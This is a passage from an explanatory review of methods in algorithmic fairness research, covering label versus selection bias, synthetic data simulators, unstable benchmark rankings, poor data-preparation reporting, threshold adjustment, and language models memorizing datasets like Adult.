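This is a linear function of *p*, so under label bias the two groups' recorded rates are also linearly related. Selection bias instead multiplies the odds of a positive label by a constant, as the extra bad loans in German Credit did, so the odds in one group are a fixed multiple of the odds in the other.

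Favier and colleagues give invented examples with men and women who hold different degrees. The table shows the share of each group with a positive label.

| | Label bias: men | Label bias: women | Selection bias: men | Selection bias: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Master's degree | 75% | 50% | 43% | 33% |
| Doctorate | 100% | 67% | 50% | 40% |

The women's rates are two thirds of the men's in the label bias example, and their odds are two thirds of the men's in the selection bias example.

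The traces can be hard to distinguish in practice. In the second example, the women's rates are also close to a fixed fraction of the men's, at 78 and 80 percent. If label bias had produced the same figures for people with master's degrees, about 39 percent of women with doctorates would have a positive label instead of the example's 40 percent. Estimating that rate to within a percentage point would require data on more than 9,000 women with doctorates. The test also works only if the first assumption is true, which the data cannot establish.

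Knowing the type of bias would help researchers choose an intervention. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, and 400 of the 500 stronger applicants and 100 of the 500 weaker ones in each group would repay. A lender who approves the stronger half accepts 50 percent of each group. Label bias leaves every applicant in the dataset, so this lender still satisfies demographic parity. But if the dataset omits half of the group B applicants who would repay, 300 stronger and 450 weaker applicants remain in that group, and the lender appears to accept 50 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B. Enforcing demographic parity on this dataset would make a fair lender depart from its rule, for example by approving 75 weaker applicants from group B.

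Favier and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with increasing amounts of bias. A method that enforces demographic parity during training performed best under label bias but struggled under selection bias, as predicted. Reweighting the training data should have worked well under selection bias, but it did worse than expected, and they could not fully explain why.

Even if we knew the recorded data perfectly, several explanations would fit it. In the bank example, the records for group B could mean that 500 people are creditworthy and the bank overlooked 100 of them, or that only 400 are creditworthy and the bank made no mistakes. Because different combinations of true labels and mistakes can fit the same biased records equally well, and some of them contain biased models, Adriaensen and colleagues do not try to learn both from those records. They take the rate of mistakes from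 outside knowledge, or estimate it from a small sample in which both the true and the recorded labels are available.

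## How can synthetic data test for unfairness that remains?

To check whether averaging removes unfairness or hides it, a researcher needs data whose true unfairness is already known. In an appendix on future research, Cooper and colleagues suggest building synthetic datasets that would stay unfair after their ensemble had dealt with arbitrary predictions. They accept that noise or statistical bias could produce such datasets, but they saw little sign of this in the benchmarks. They mention two reasons for not building any synthetic datasets themselves, but clearly explain only that they wanted to study the datasets fairness researchers actually use.

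That is a reasonable limit for a study of research practice, but it means they never tested the ensemble on data with a known gap. They recommend synthetic data for later theoretical work, for example on combining votes with separate thresholds for each group.

### Simulated data and synthetic copies

"Synthetic data" can mean simulated data or a synthetic copy of a real dataset. To simulate data, a researcher specifies how people's features, true outcomes and observed labels arise, then generates as many records as needed. To make a synthetic copy, a researcher trains a program on the real dataset to generate new records with similar statistics.

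In simulated data, the researcher knows who would really have repaid or reoffended, and can compare a model's predictions with both the observed labels and the true ones. Synthetic copies of real datasets are useful for sharing medical or financial records without exposing real people, but they cannot test for the remaining unfairness, because a copy of COMPAS would still contain arrests rather than crimes.

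### What the main simulators can insert

*Bias on Demand* (Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) introduced a synthetic data generator that can insert historical bias, which changes people's real circumstances, or measurement bias, which changes only what the data record about them. *Investigating Bias with a Synthetic Data Generator* (Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed a similar framework.

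A loan simulator in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) expresses the same distinction in equations. A person's salary is

*R* = −β*A* + *N*,

where *A* is 1 for members of the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else, *N* is a random salary, and β is the strength of the historical bias. If β is 5,000, members of the group really earn 5,000 less, and fewer of them can repay. For measurement bias, the researcher could instead set β to zero and subtract 5,000 from the recorded salary. The salary column would look the same, but the group would repay as often as everyone else, and a model that trusted the column would refuse too many of its members.

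Historical and measurement bias are harder to separate in labels. Adriaensen and colleagues point out that the two are mathematically equivalent in their simplified version of Bias on Demand. The researcher therefore has to decide before running the simulation whether the group actually repays less often or the bank records its repayments wrongly.

*A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that treats the starting dataset as correct, splits it into training and test data, and damages only the training data. The user can remove people from one group, distort features or change labels, then choose a model, a fairness intervention and the measures to report. Because the test data stay intact, the user can see whether the intervention repaired the damage. In one demonstration, an intervention seemed to improve accuracy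 on damaged test data, and by more as the damage increased, but it did not significantly improve accuracy on the intact data.

In their main case study, Akpinar and colleagues tested a theorem by Blum and Stangl about data in which many people with positive labels are missing from the smaller group. According to the theorem, training a model on such data to satisfy equalized odds can still recover the best rule for the complete population, if both groups have the same base rate and there is enough data. Akpinar's team simulated a minority of 20 percent, deleted varying shares of its positive cases, and repeated each experiment 50 times. On average, the resulting model agreed with the best rule on 84 percent of test cases with 300 training records, 94 percent with 3,000, and 98 percent with 30,000.

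With 3,000 records, ordinary training did better than the intervention if no more than a fifth of the minority's positive cases were missing. The test was hard because the researchers also reversed 40 percent of all labels at random, and the intervention would probably need fewer records if the data were less noisy. Still, the result suggests that an intervention with a mathematical guarantee could fail on a dataset the size of German Credit. When the researchers gave the groups different base rates, the intervention failed even with 30,000 training records, because the best rule no longer satisfied equalized odds.

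In *Introducing a Family of Synthetic Datasets for Research on Bias*, Blanzeisky, Cunningham and Kennedy (2021) simulated Irish mortgage applications, with features such as income, occupation and house value. Their largest dataset has 37,607 records. Users can change the share of good borrowers, add noise to the credit score, and move the age that separates younger applicants from older ones. Moving this age changes who belongs to the younger group as well as its size, so users cannot study group size on its own. No setting makes the labels less accurate for one group.

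Blanzeisky and colleagues measure underestimation, the share of younger applicants whom the model predicts to be good borrowers divided by the share who actually are. A score of 1 means the model approves the right number of younger applicants, but not necessarily the right ones, so this measure cannot replace error rates.

### How researchers used simulations in 2026

Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026), in *FairSelect*, tested twelve fairness interventions, alone and in combination, on simulated medical records. They based the features on summary statistics from a real glaucoma dataset, then created separate datasets, each designed to contain a problem that a particular intervention should correct. For example, one had very few positive cases in a small group, and another had wrong labels near the boundary between positive and negative.

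On these datasets, single interventions reduced the gap in error rates by an average of 1.8 percentage points, and combinations by 3.3 points. Souligne and colleagues then predicted strokes among 11,160 real patients with an irregular heartbeat. For these patients, only 22 percent of single interventions reduced the gap, and on average it grew by 7 points. With combinations, 26 percent reduced the gap, and on average it grew by 16 points.

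This could mean that the simulations were too favorable to the interventions, but the real data also made the test harder. The patients in the test set came from different states and later years than those in the training set. They were also grouped by both race and gender. If strokes were equally common in every group, the test set would contain only about 50 strokes among Black women and 50 among Black men, and the margin of error for the share of strokes missed in either group could be 14 percentage points. The contrast between the simulated and real results is a good reason to distrust success on a matching simulation, but it does not show how much each cause contributed.

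*Where to Intervene?* tests whether fairness interventions still work on copies of datasets made with differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to limit how much any one person's record can affect the result. It uses Bias on Demand alongside Adult, COMPAS and newer census data from Utah. The researchers trained models on either the original training data or a private copy, with or without an intervention, and tested them all on original data. They repeated this with 20 random seeds and 12 levels of privacy.

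Across the four datasets, adding an intervention to a private copy reduced the gap in true positive rates by 12 points on average and the gap in positive predictions by 9 points, but increased the gap in accuracy by 2 points. Adjusting the finished predictions worked better than changing the data or the training. One of the training methods helped on the simulated data but gave no reliable benefit elsewhere, so testing it only on the simulation would have overstated its benefit.

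The benchmark's simulated data had 30,000 records, and the researchers adjusted the settings until the fairness measures showed strong bias. The strong bias makes it easier to see whether an intervention has any effect. But because the researchers tuned the data to produce it, the size of the original gap is not evidence of how much unfairness is common in practice.

### An experiment with a known answer

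The following design would test whether a known gap remains after a vote among many models, which neither study set out to do. It is simple enough that we can calculate most of the results in advance.

Suppose groups A and B have the same distribution of ability to repay, *Z*, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A person repays if *Z* is above zero, so half of each group would repay. These true outcomes stay fixed throughout the experiment. The lender sees two features. The first is *Z* plus random noise with standard deviation σ, and the second is irrelevant. The best rule is to approve everyone whose first feature is above zero. Its false positive rate and false negative rate are both

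arctan(σ)/π,

which is 14.8 percent when σ is 0.5.

Group B makes up 20 percent of the 100,000 training records. The researcher trains 101 logistic regressions that do not receive the group as an input, takes a majority vote, and tests the result on 500,000 new people from each group. With so many people, the margin of error for a gap in the true error rates is at most 0.3 points. The researcher then changes one thing at a time for group B:

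- **Feature noise.** σ rises from 0.5 to 1.
- **Pattern.** The second feature now carries the information, and the first is irrelevant.
- **Random label errors.** The bank records a random 20 percent of the people who repay as defaulters.
- **Concentrated label errors.** In one neighborhood, home to 30 percent of group B and nobody from group A, the bank records everyone as a defaulter. The models see where people live.
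- **Selection.** Half of the applicants whose first feature is below zero never enter the data.

The table shows the expected gaps after voting, in percentage points. The first number is the gap in false positive rates and the second is the gap in false negative rates. A plus sign means the rate is higher for group B. For selection, the second column covers the people in the data and the third covers all applicants.

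| Change for group B | Gap by observed labels | Gap by true labels | What would refute the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | A gap in either column |
| Feature noise | +10 / +10 | +10 / +10 | Voting or more records close the gap |
| Pattern | +26 / +26 | +26 / +26 | The gap remains with a separate rule for each group |
| Random label errors | +12 / 0 | 0 / 0 | A gap by the true labels |
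| Concentrated label errors | −7 / 0 | −4 / +26 | The observed false negative rates reveal the true gap |
| Selection | +11 / −7 | 0 / 0 | A gap among all applicants |

With concentrated label errors, the models refuse 40 percent of the people in group B who would repay, compared with 15 percent in group A. Yet the observed false negative rates are equal, as in the earlier bank example. Random label errors make a fair model look unfair, with an observed gap of 12 points. Closing that gap would require treating the groups differently, which would create a real gap. In every row, the models would agree about almost everyone, so measuring self-consistency would not reveal these problems.

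The researcher should also vary group B's share of the data. In the pattern setting, the models weight the two features in proportion to the groups' sizes. If group B makes up 5 percent of the records, the gap in error rates should be 34 points. If it makes up half, the gap should disappear, with both groups at an error rate of 28 percent. Collecting more records from group B would therefore equalize the error rates partly by making predictions for group A worse.

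Reducing the number of records cannot create a true gap when both groups have the same features and follow the same rule. To study variance, the researcher should fit a separate rule for each group and lower the total to 1,000 records, with 50 from group B. Single models should then make more mistakes about group B.

A simulator can draw 101 entirely new training sets. With a real dataset, all 101 bootstrap samples would reuse the same 50 people, and a vote could not correct for anything unusual about them. A vote among models trained on new sets should therefore remove most of the gap, and more of it than a vote among bootstrap models. If a gap remained with new training sets and did not shrink as the sets grew from 1,000 to 100,000 records, variance could not explain it.

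Most of these predictions follow from the design by arithmetic, so a different result would probably mean a programming error. The experiment becomes more informative when the researcher replaces the logistic regressions with random forests, lets the ensemble abstain or adds an intervention, because the formulas above no longer determine the result. If the ensemble abstains, the researcher can count the errors it would have made on the people it set aside, since the simulator holds their true outcomes.

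### Do copies of real data preserve the gaps?

Synthetic copies of real records can change the gaps a researcher wants to measure, so starting from a copy is not necessarily safer than starting from an invented population.

Bhanot, Baldini and colleagues (2022), in *Downstream Fairness Caveats with Synthetic Healthcare Data*, made synthetic copies of two medical datasets with a neural network designed to protect patients' privacy. They trained random forests on the real data and on the copies, then tested both on real patients, and repeated this ten times. In data on heart disease, models trained on real data had almost no gap in true positive rates between women and men, but models trained on the copies had a larger one. In data on deaths after intensive care, models trained on real data favored White patients. Training on the copies reduced this gap and sometimes reversed it. The share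 of Black patients also fell, from 9.9 percent in the real data to 6.5 percent in the copies.

Yuan and Wang (2025), in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, were more optimistic. They want auditors to make a private synthetic copy of the data, delete the original records, and use the copy to test any later model. They tested existing models on real data and on 100 copies, using six fairness measures. The average difference between results on the real data and on the copies was below 10 points for every model and dataset. They concluded that the copies are a good approximation.

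A difference of 10 points is large when the gaps themselves are small. For a random forest on Adult, the six gaps between women and men averaged 9.2 points on the real data and 2.1 on the copies. The gap in positive predictions fell from 19.3 points to 1.1, so an auditor who had kept only the copies would have missed it. On COMPAS, by contrast, the gap in false positive rates between women and men grew from 2.5 points to 8.0.

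The two studies differ more in their standards for an accurate copy than in their results. Yuan and Wang's method also helps explain the errors. It directly preserves the relationships between only enough pairs of columns to link all the columns in a tree. For a table with 15 columns, that is 14 of the 105 pairs. If sex and income are not one of those pairs, the copy may lose much of the association between them. Copies were more accurate when Yuan and Wang told the program to preserve the link between the protected attribute and the label.

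Checking synthetic data against the records used to generate it can also mislead researchers. *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (2026) examines programs that generate extra records for a rare class. It measures the share of new records whose nearest real neighbor belongs to the common class, which suggests that the new record has the wrong label. On some clinical data, this share was close to zero when the neighbors came from the records the program had used, but about 80 percent when they came from real records it had not used.

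### Can researchers trust a simulation they designed?

A researcher who writes both a method and its test can easily choose a problem that the method solves well. FairSelect's datasets were openly designed this way, and the results on real patients show why success on such data is weak evidence. *Position* (2025), a paper about machine learning methods that estimate causes and effects, recommends that researchers state the causal models they study, the questions they ask, the training data, the algorithm that generates the examples, and how often it produces each kind of example. The last item matters because a method that fails under label bias will still have a good average if only one simulated dataset in ten contains label bias.

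Disclosing an experiment's settings helps readers notice choices that favor a particular result, but does not prevent researchers from making them. Akpinar and colleagues report that they chose their settings early to match the theorem and never changed them to obtain particular results. Researchers could guard against favorable choices more strongly by publishing their settings and predictions before running the experiment, and by testing every method on every kind of problem, including those it was not meant to solve.

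Another objection is that the simulated mechanism may not occur in real life. Banks may never make random label errors, and real features seldom follow a bell curve. Success in a simulation therefore shows only that a method works when the world resembles the simulation. But if a method fails in a simple simulation that meets all its assumptions, its failure is still a serious warning about using it on messier data.

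Researchers can make simulations more realistic while still controlling the bias. *fAux* (2022) combines two real datasets, one informative about the label and the other about the protected attribute. The researcher sets how strongly the label and the attribute are related, while the features keep the noise and irregular patterns of real data.

Rodriguez (2019), in *In Defense of Synthetic Data*, argues that people who treat synthetic data as second-rate wrongly assume that raw data are clean and unbiased. Real data may also lack some important cases. *Synthetic Data for Social Good* (2017) gives the example of a Black job candidate who is rejected while White candidates with similar qualifications receive offers. A researcher can generate many such groups of similar candidates to test how a hiring model treats them, even if the employer's records contain none.

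### Taking the simulator's ranges from real data

Basing the synthetic data's settings on real datasets can at least keep them plausible. The number of records could range from 1,000, as in German Credit, to a million, as in a bank fraud dataset. The smaller group's share could range from 4 percent, the share of foreign workers in German Credit, to one half. Label errors could be based on the student dataset with two labels, with 15 percent of the positive cases wrongly recorded in one group and 30 percent in the other, and the errors concentrated among students who studied little.

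We can use estimates of noise to choose the range for σ. One of Chen and colleagues' estimates of the lowest achievable error on Adult ranged from 4 to 19 percent across women and men. By the formula above, these errors correspond to σ from about 0.13 to 0.68. This range is only a rough guide, because far fewer than half of the people in Adult have a positive label.

Some settings, such as COMPAS, have no such source. A researcher would then have to try a range of possible label errors and keep all those that reproduce the observed data. Several will usually fit, and they can imply different gaps between groups. In the experiment with random label errors, for example, the true gap in false positive rates is zero, but the same records would mean a real gap of 12 points if the bank had made no mistakes.

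A researcher who had only those records should therefore report that the gap could be from 0 to 12 points. Outside evidence about the labels could narrow this range. If the bank investigated a random sample of 300 people in group B whom it had recorded as defaulters, it could estimate the share of wrong labels among all such people to within about 4 percentage points.

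## What goes wrong when methods are judged on a few datasets?

Comparing a new fairness method with older ones on two or three public datasets is informative only if a method that does well on those datasets tends to do well on others.

### Rankings change from one dataset to the next

*Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) examined how much the choice of dataset matters. It introduced FairGround, a collection of 44 datasets with software that loads, cleans and splits them in a standard way. The datasets range from 118 records to more than 3.2 million. Many contain several protected attributes, and pairing datasets with these attributes produced 136 test scenarios.

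In each scenario, the researchers compared seven fairness interventions with an ordinary logistic regression. Two of the interventions change the data, four change the training, and one sets a separate score threshold for each group after training. Across 136 scenarios, with five random splits each, the eight methods produced 5,440 models.

The interventions often changed a measure of accuracy or fairness by no more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they narrowed a fairness gap by more than that, accuracy often fell. Three methods tended to rank well, but their ranks varied considerably between scenarios, and no method was best in all of them. One of the three, which re-encodes the data before training, sometimes failed to produce a usable model.

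A change of less than 0.01 is not always a failure, because some models may already have had almost no gap. Some of the variation in rankings must also be due to chance, especially on the smallest datasets, but Simson and colleagues could predict a substantial part of that variation from the properties of each dataset. One property, how well the other features revealed the protected attribute, mattered for all seven methods. Differences in base rates mattered a great deal for some methods and hardly at all for others. Testing on three datasets therefore shows how a method performs under three sets of conditions, which may not include the reader's.

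With so few datasets, a method can also easily win by luck. Suppose a new method is no better than an old one, and each is equally likely to come out ahead on any dataset. If each paper compares them on three datasets, the new method will win on all three in one paper out of eight. If a researcher tries ten datasets and reports only three, there is about a 95 percent chance that the new method wins on at least three of the ten, which is enough to report only wins.

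This instability was already known. Simson and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison by Friedler and colleagues on the importance of how researchers split data into training and test sets, and FairGround supplies standard splits for this reason. Standard splits make results repeatable, but if every paper used the same one, chance features of that split would affect all of their results.

### Papers often leave out how they prepared the data

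Two papers that name the same dataset may not report the same test. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, reviewed 142 publications, dated up to 2021, that used 36 tabular datasets between them. They counted each use of a dataset in a publication as a separate experiment, for a total of 280, of which 262 involved a prediction task.

In 16 percent of those 262 experiments, the reviewers could not work out what the model predicted, and in 9 percent they could not work out the protected attribute. There was too little information about the features in 37 percent of the experiments, and readers had to guess them in another 13 percent. Source code was available for only 39 percent of all 280 experiments. The reviewers found largely the same habits in papers from 2023, although many researchers had adopted the newer census data.

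Many papers also drop small groups. COMPAS has six racial categories, and the reviewers could reconstruct how 59 publications handled them. Of these, 38 removed some groups, 20 merged groups, and one kept the data as they were. Two groups remained in 53 of the publications. Keeping only Black and White defendants removes 1,064 of the 7,214 people in ProPublica's file.

There are practical reasons for leaving groups out. Many methods work only with two groups, and error rates for very small groups are unreliable. But reporting a wide uncertainty interval is more informative than leaving a group out, and leaving groups out can make a model look fairer. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained models on the newer census income task with four racial groups. In the most accurate model, one of the two error rates differed by 38 percentage points between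 two of the groups. When they repeated the experiment with only White and Black people, the gap was 16 points. For any one model, the largest gap among four groups is always at least as large as the gap between any two of them.

Some protected attributes are missing altogether. None of the 36 datasets that Simson and colleagues reviewed recorded religion. Only three recorded a disability or health condition, and no experiment used it to compare groups.

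To see whether such choices affect results, the reviewers looked at nine articles that used Bank Marketing. Between them, the articles used seven setups, which differed in which of two versions of the data they used, which attribute they treated as protected and how they grouped people by age. The reviewers trained 13 models in each setup, ranked them by accuracy and by fairness, and compared the rankings across setups. A rank correlation of 1 means two setups put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.75 for a measure of accuracy but only 0.04 for equalized odds, a measure of fairness.

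Part of this disagreement is reasonable. Some setups compared age groups and others compared occupations or marital status, and a model that is fair by age may be unfair by marital status. As with German Credit, the choice of age groups can also change the answer. Suppose 300 customers would open an account: 50 under 25, 200 between 25 and 60, and 50 over 60. A model misses 40 percent of the youngest group, 20 percent of the middle group and none of the oldest.

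| Comparison | False negative rates | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 / everyone else | 40% / 16% | 24 points |
| 25 to 60 / everyone else | 20% / 20% | 0 points |

Three of the nine articles divided people in the second way.

### The same model can pass one test and fail another

To make such choices visible, *One Model Many Scores* (2023) adapts multiverse analysis, a method from psychology. The researcher lists the decisions behind a result and the reasonable options for each, runs every combination, and reports all the results. Five decisions with three options each would give 243 results.

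The paper applies this to models that predict who has public health insurance. It finds that the same model can get vastly different fairness scores depending only on how it is evaluated. A company could make a discriminatory model look fair by choosing a convenient test. A multiverse analysis would show where the chosen result falls in the full range of scores. But the range is only as meaningful as the evaluation options included in it. For example, a range that mixes error rates with errors as a share of the whole group combines measures of different things.

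Even the way a computer rounds numbers can change a model's decisions about some people. Using census, mortgage and hospital data, Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, kept the model, the people, the threshold and the test the same and changed only how the computer ran the model. A faster mode of multiplication, which rounds more coarsely, changed 41 of a small language model's 204,204 decisions on one chip and 39 on another, and the people affected were only partly the same. The faster mode did not change the outcome of any fairness test in the main analysis.

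Compressed models, which companies use to save computing power, differed more from the originals. One compressed language model predicted that 54 percent of people had a job, while the original predicted 45 percent. The gap between men and women in positive predictions fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points, below the study's limit of 5. But when Zhang and Chu made the compressed model predict jobs for as many people as the original did, the gap was 5.4 points, above the limit again.

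At the study's main thresholds, rounding changed a pass or fail result only when the gap was already so close to the limit that the sample was too small to show which side it fell on. Rounding therefore matters much less than sample size, especially on a dataset as small as German Credit.

### How much have newer methods improved on a simple one?

Since 2016, hundreds of papers have presented methods that were supposed to equalize error rates better than Hardt and colleagues' simple method, which sets a separate score threshold for each group after training. Cruz and Hardt argue that many of the comparisons were unfair to the simple method. Hardt helped invent that method, so he is not a neutral judge, but the code and detailed results are public.

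They identify two common errors, which an invented example can illustrate.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 81% | 12 points |
| Ordinary model, thresholds adjusted to remove the gap | 76% | 0 points |
| New method | 79% | 4 points |
| Ordinary model, thresholds adjusted to leave a gap of 4 points | 78% | 4 points |
| New method, thresholds reset for accuracy alone | 82% | 12 points |

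A paper might compare only the second and third rows and report that the new method is 3 points more accurate. But the new method still has a gap of 4 points. If the simple method is allowed the same gap, its accuracy rises to 78 percent, and the new method's advantage shrinks to 1 point.

The last row suggests where the remaining point comes from. Here, the researcher ignores fairness and chooses the thresholds that make predictions from the new method's scores most accurate, a step Cruz and Hardt call "unprocessing". The result is 1 point more accurate than the ordinary model, perhaps because the new method uses a stronger type of model. That advantage has nothing to do with how the new method reduces the gap, and the simple method could use the same scores.

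Cruz and Hardt tested this on the five newer census tasks. For each task, they took 20 combinations of model type and training method, some with a fairness intervention, and trained 50 versions of each with different settings. They unprocessed all 1,000 models and picked the most accurate one, regardless of fairness. Then they adjusted its thresholds to allow a gap of 0, 1, 2 points and so on, and compared the results with all 1,000 original models on new data.

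At every size of gap, the adjusted model was at least as accurate as any of the others, within the margin of error. The same was true with only two racial groups and on a health survey. The 11 comparisons covered 11,000 models in total. The researchers left out COMPAS and German Credit because both have known problems.

A proof by Hardt and colleagues gives a reason to expect this result. It shows that if a model's scores are close to the best possible, adjusting the thresholds is close to the best way of equalizing error rates. Other researchers found exceptions for some ways of measuring error, but these exceptions did not appear in the census data. On three of the five tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with one of the newer interventions. But these interventions helped by improving the scores, and adjusting the thresholds still gave the best balance between accuracy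 and equal error rates.

The study covers only five interventions, one kind of fairness and no images or text. Separate thresholds require knowing each person's group, which a lender may not know or be allowed to use. Making the error rates exactly equal can also require deciding some people's cases at random. In such cases, a more complicated method may still be worth using.

FairGround also included separate thresholds among its seven interventions, but found that no intervention was consistently best. The two results are compatible. FairGround applied the thresholds to logistic regression, while some competing methods used other types of model, and its rankings did not compare methods at the same size of gap. It also includes much smaller datasets, where thresholds that work for the people in the training data may not work for other people.

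### Have language models already seen the test data?

A test measures how a model treats new people only if the model has not seen their labels. Adult and German Credit have been online since the 1990s, and developers train language models on large amounts of text from the internet, so these models may have already seen the labels.

Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorized popular datasets. They asked each model to continue a file word for word, starting either from its first rows or from a random place. Both models could continue the beginning of Adult, but there was no evidence that they knew rows from the middle. The first rows of popular datasets often appear in programming tutorials and notebooks, which may explain the difference. Both models failed both tests on a newer census income dataset from 2022. Four of five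 openly available models also knew the beginning of Adult.

These tests can prove memorization but cannot rule it out, since a model may have memorized rows that the questions don't elicit. The tests also covered only models from 2024 and earlier. Larger models tend to memorize more, so researchers should test current models instead of relying on these results.

Memorization affected accuracy. When Bordt and colleagues slightly altered the numbers or changed the format of datasets that the models had been trained on, accuracy fell by an average of 6 percentage points. The same changes made no difference on datasets that were new to the models. The average includes some datasets that the models had memorized much more thoroughly than Adult, so it does not measure how inflated results on Adult are. An earlier version of the work, *Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt and Nori, 2024), noted that a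 model may have learned a dataset's general statistics without memorizing its rows. Good predictions on such a dataset may not come from memorized answers.

Memorized labels could also hide unfairness. Suppose a model's false negative rate for new applicants is 40 percent in one group and 20 percent in another. If the model has memorized the correct labels for half of the test set in each group, the measured rates fall to 20 and 10 percent. The measured gap is then 10 points, although the gap for new applicants is still 20.

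Removing duplicates does not always keep test data out of a model's training data. Copies of a table can have different column names, so a check for identical rows may miss them. In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) found that the training data of Tabula-8B, a language model trained specifically on tables, included test data from some of the datasets on which it scored best. On 64 yes-or-no tasks, the model's median advantage over always predicting the more common label was only 2.5 percentage points. None of the five earlier papers they surveyed had made this comparison.

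Researchers still test language models on the old datasets. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Adult, COMPAS and the Taiwanese credit card data to compare eight conventional fairness interventions with eight ways of prompting a language model. The conventional methods had average fairness gaps 48 to 60 percent smaller, depending on the measure, and accuracy 11 percent higher. Four stronger language models also did worse than the conventional methods on Adult.

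Li and colleagues could not rule out that the language models had been trained on the data. But the models performed worse even though memorization would probably have helped them, so it is unlikely to explain the main result. Memorization would be a much bigger problem for a paper in which the language model performed best. The strongest models in the comparison are from 2025, so current ones may do better.

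Earlier studies had been more favorable to language models. Li and colleagues attribute this largely to those studies' test sets, which had equal numbers of people from each group and with each label. They tried the same prompting methods on balanced samples and random samples of 512 people from the Adult dataset.

| Average gap across methods | Balanced sample | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictions, women and men | 7.4 points | 16.2 points |
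| Positive predictions, racial groups | 5.7 points | 11.5 points |
| True positive rates, women and men | 9.3 points | 8.9 points |
| True positive rates, racial groups | 9.0 points | 17.2 points |

We would expect the first two rows, because a balanced sample gives both groups the same base rate. True positive rates should not depend on the balance, and the gap between women and men hardly changed. The increase in the gap between racial groups could be mostly chance, since a random sample of 512 people from Adult contains only about six Black high earners.

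Another way to deal with memorization is to train a model without any real data. The model in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* learned from 300,000 simulated tables, so it cannot have memorized Adult or COMPAS. Its developers accept that simulated tables may lack some of the social patterns in real ones, which makes tests on real data more important. But one of those tests compares men and women in German Credit, and avoiding memorization does not fix the faults in that dataset.

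### Why researchers should still share datasets

Shared datasets make methods easier to compare. Li and colleagues could compare language models with conventional methods partly because researchers working on each had been using the same data. If every paper introduced its own dataset, readers could not tell whether a better result came from the method or from an easier task.

Faults in familiar datasets are also more likely to be known, such as the extra recidivists in COMPAS, while a new dataset may contain equally serious errors that nobody has found yet. But familiarity doesn't ensure that errors are fixed quickly, since the wrong codes in German Credit went uncorrected for 25 years.

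Fabris and colleagues give the best argument for testing on real data, which is that nobody made the data to suit a method. FairSelect's poor results on real patients show why this matters. But researchers can still choose or prepare real datasets in ways that favor a method. Real data protect against a biased test only if researchers make these choices before they see the results.

Using more datasets would help with unstable rankings, but Simson and colleagues warn that a large collection could encourage researchers to treat fairness as a competition for the best scores. A method that ranks first on all 44 datasets could still do harm in a court where judges ignore its recommendations for some defendants. Shared benchmarks help test whether a method works as its inventors say, but an institution that wants to use it also needs evidence from its own decisions.

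### What should a paper report?

Researchers could make it less likely that a method will look good by luck if they named their datasets in advance and reported every result. FairGround offers selections of 5 and 22 scenarios on which the interventions' results differ as much as possible. Testing on more datasets creates more chances for a false positive. With 136 independent tests at the usual 5 percent level, about seven would show a significant difference even if the method did nothing, so researchers should correct for the number of tests.

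Researchers should compare a new method with a strong version of the simple alternative, which is to adjust group thresholds on equally good scores. The comparison should be made at the same size of gap between groups, and Cruz and Hardt provide free software for this. It should also include a model that gives everyone the same prediction, since a method that is barely more accurate than that has not achieved much.

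Researchers who evaluate a language model should name the exact version and test whether it has memorized the data. Bordt and colleagues published a tool for this, tabmemcheck. Researchers can also compare results on the original data, on a slightly altered copy, and on data released after the model's training ended. Current models may have been trained on the 2022 census data, which were new to GPT-4.

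Zhang and Chu recommend that auditors list the hardware, software and numerical precision they will accept before scoring anyone, and report how much results vary across them. The auditor should make this list because a company could leave out the configurations in which its model fails. For most academic papers, naming the configuration is probably enough unless a result is very close to a limit.

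Describing how the data were prepared takes the least effort. Simson and colleagues ask researchers to explain which version of a dataset they used, why they chose it and what they did to it. For COMPAS, this would take a few sentences. A paper could state that it used ProPublica's two-year file without the 998 people scored after April 1, 2014, that the label is a new arrest within two years, and which features the model received. It could then list the number of people in each of the six racial categories and both error rates for each, with uncertainty intervals, even where an interval is too wide to support a conclusion.
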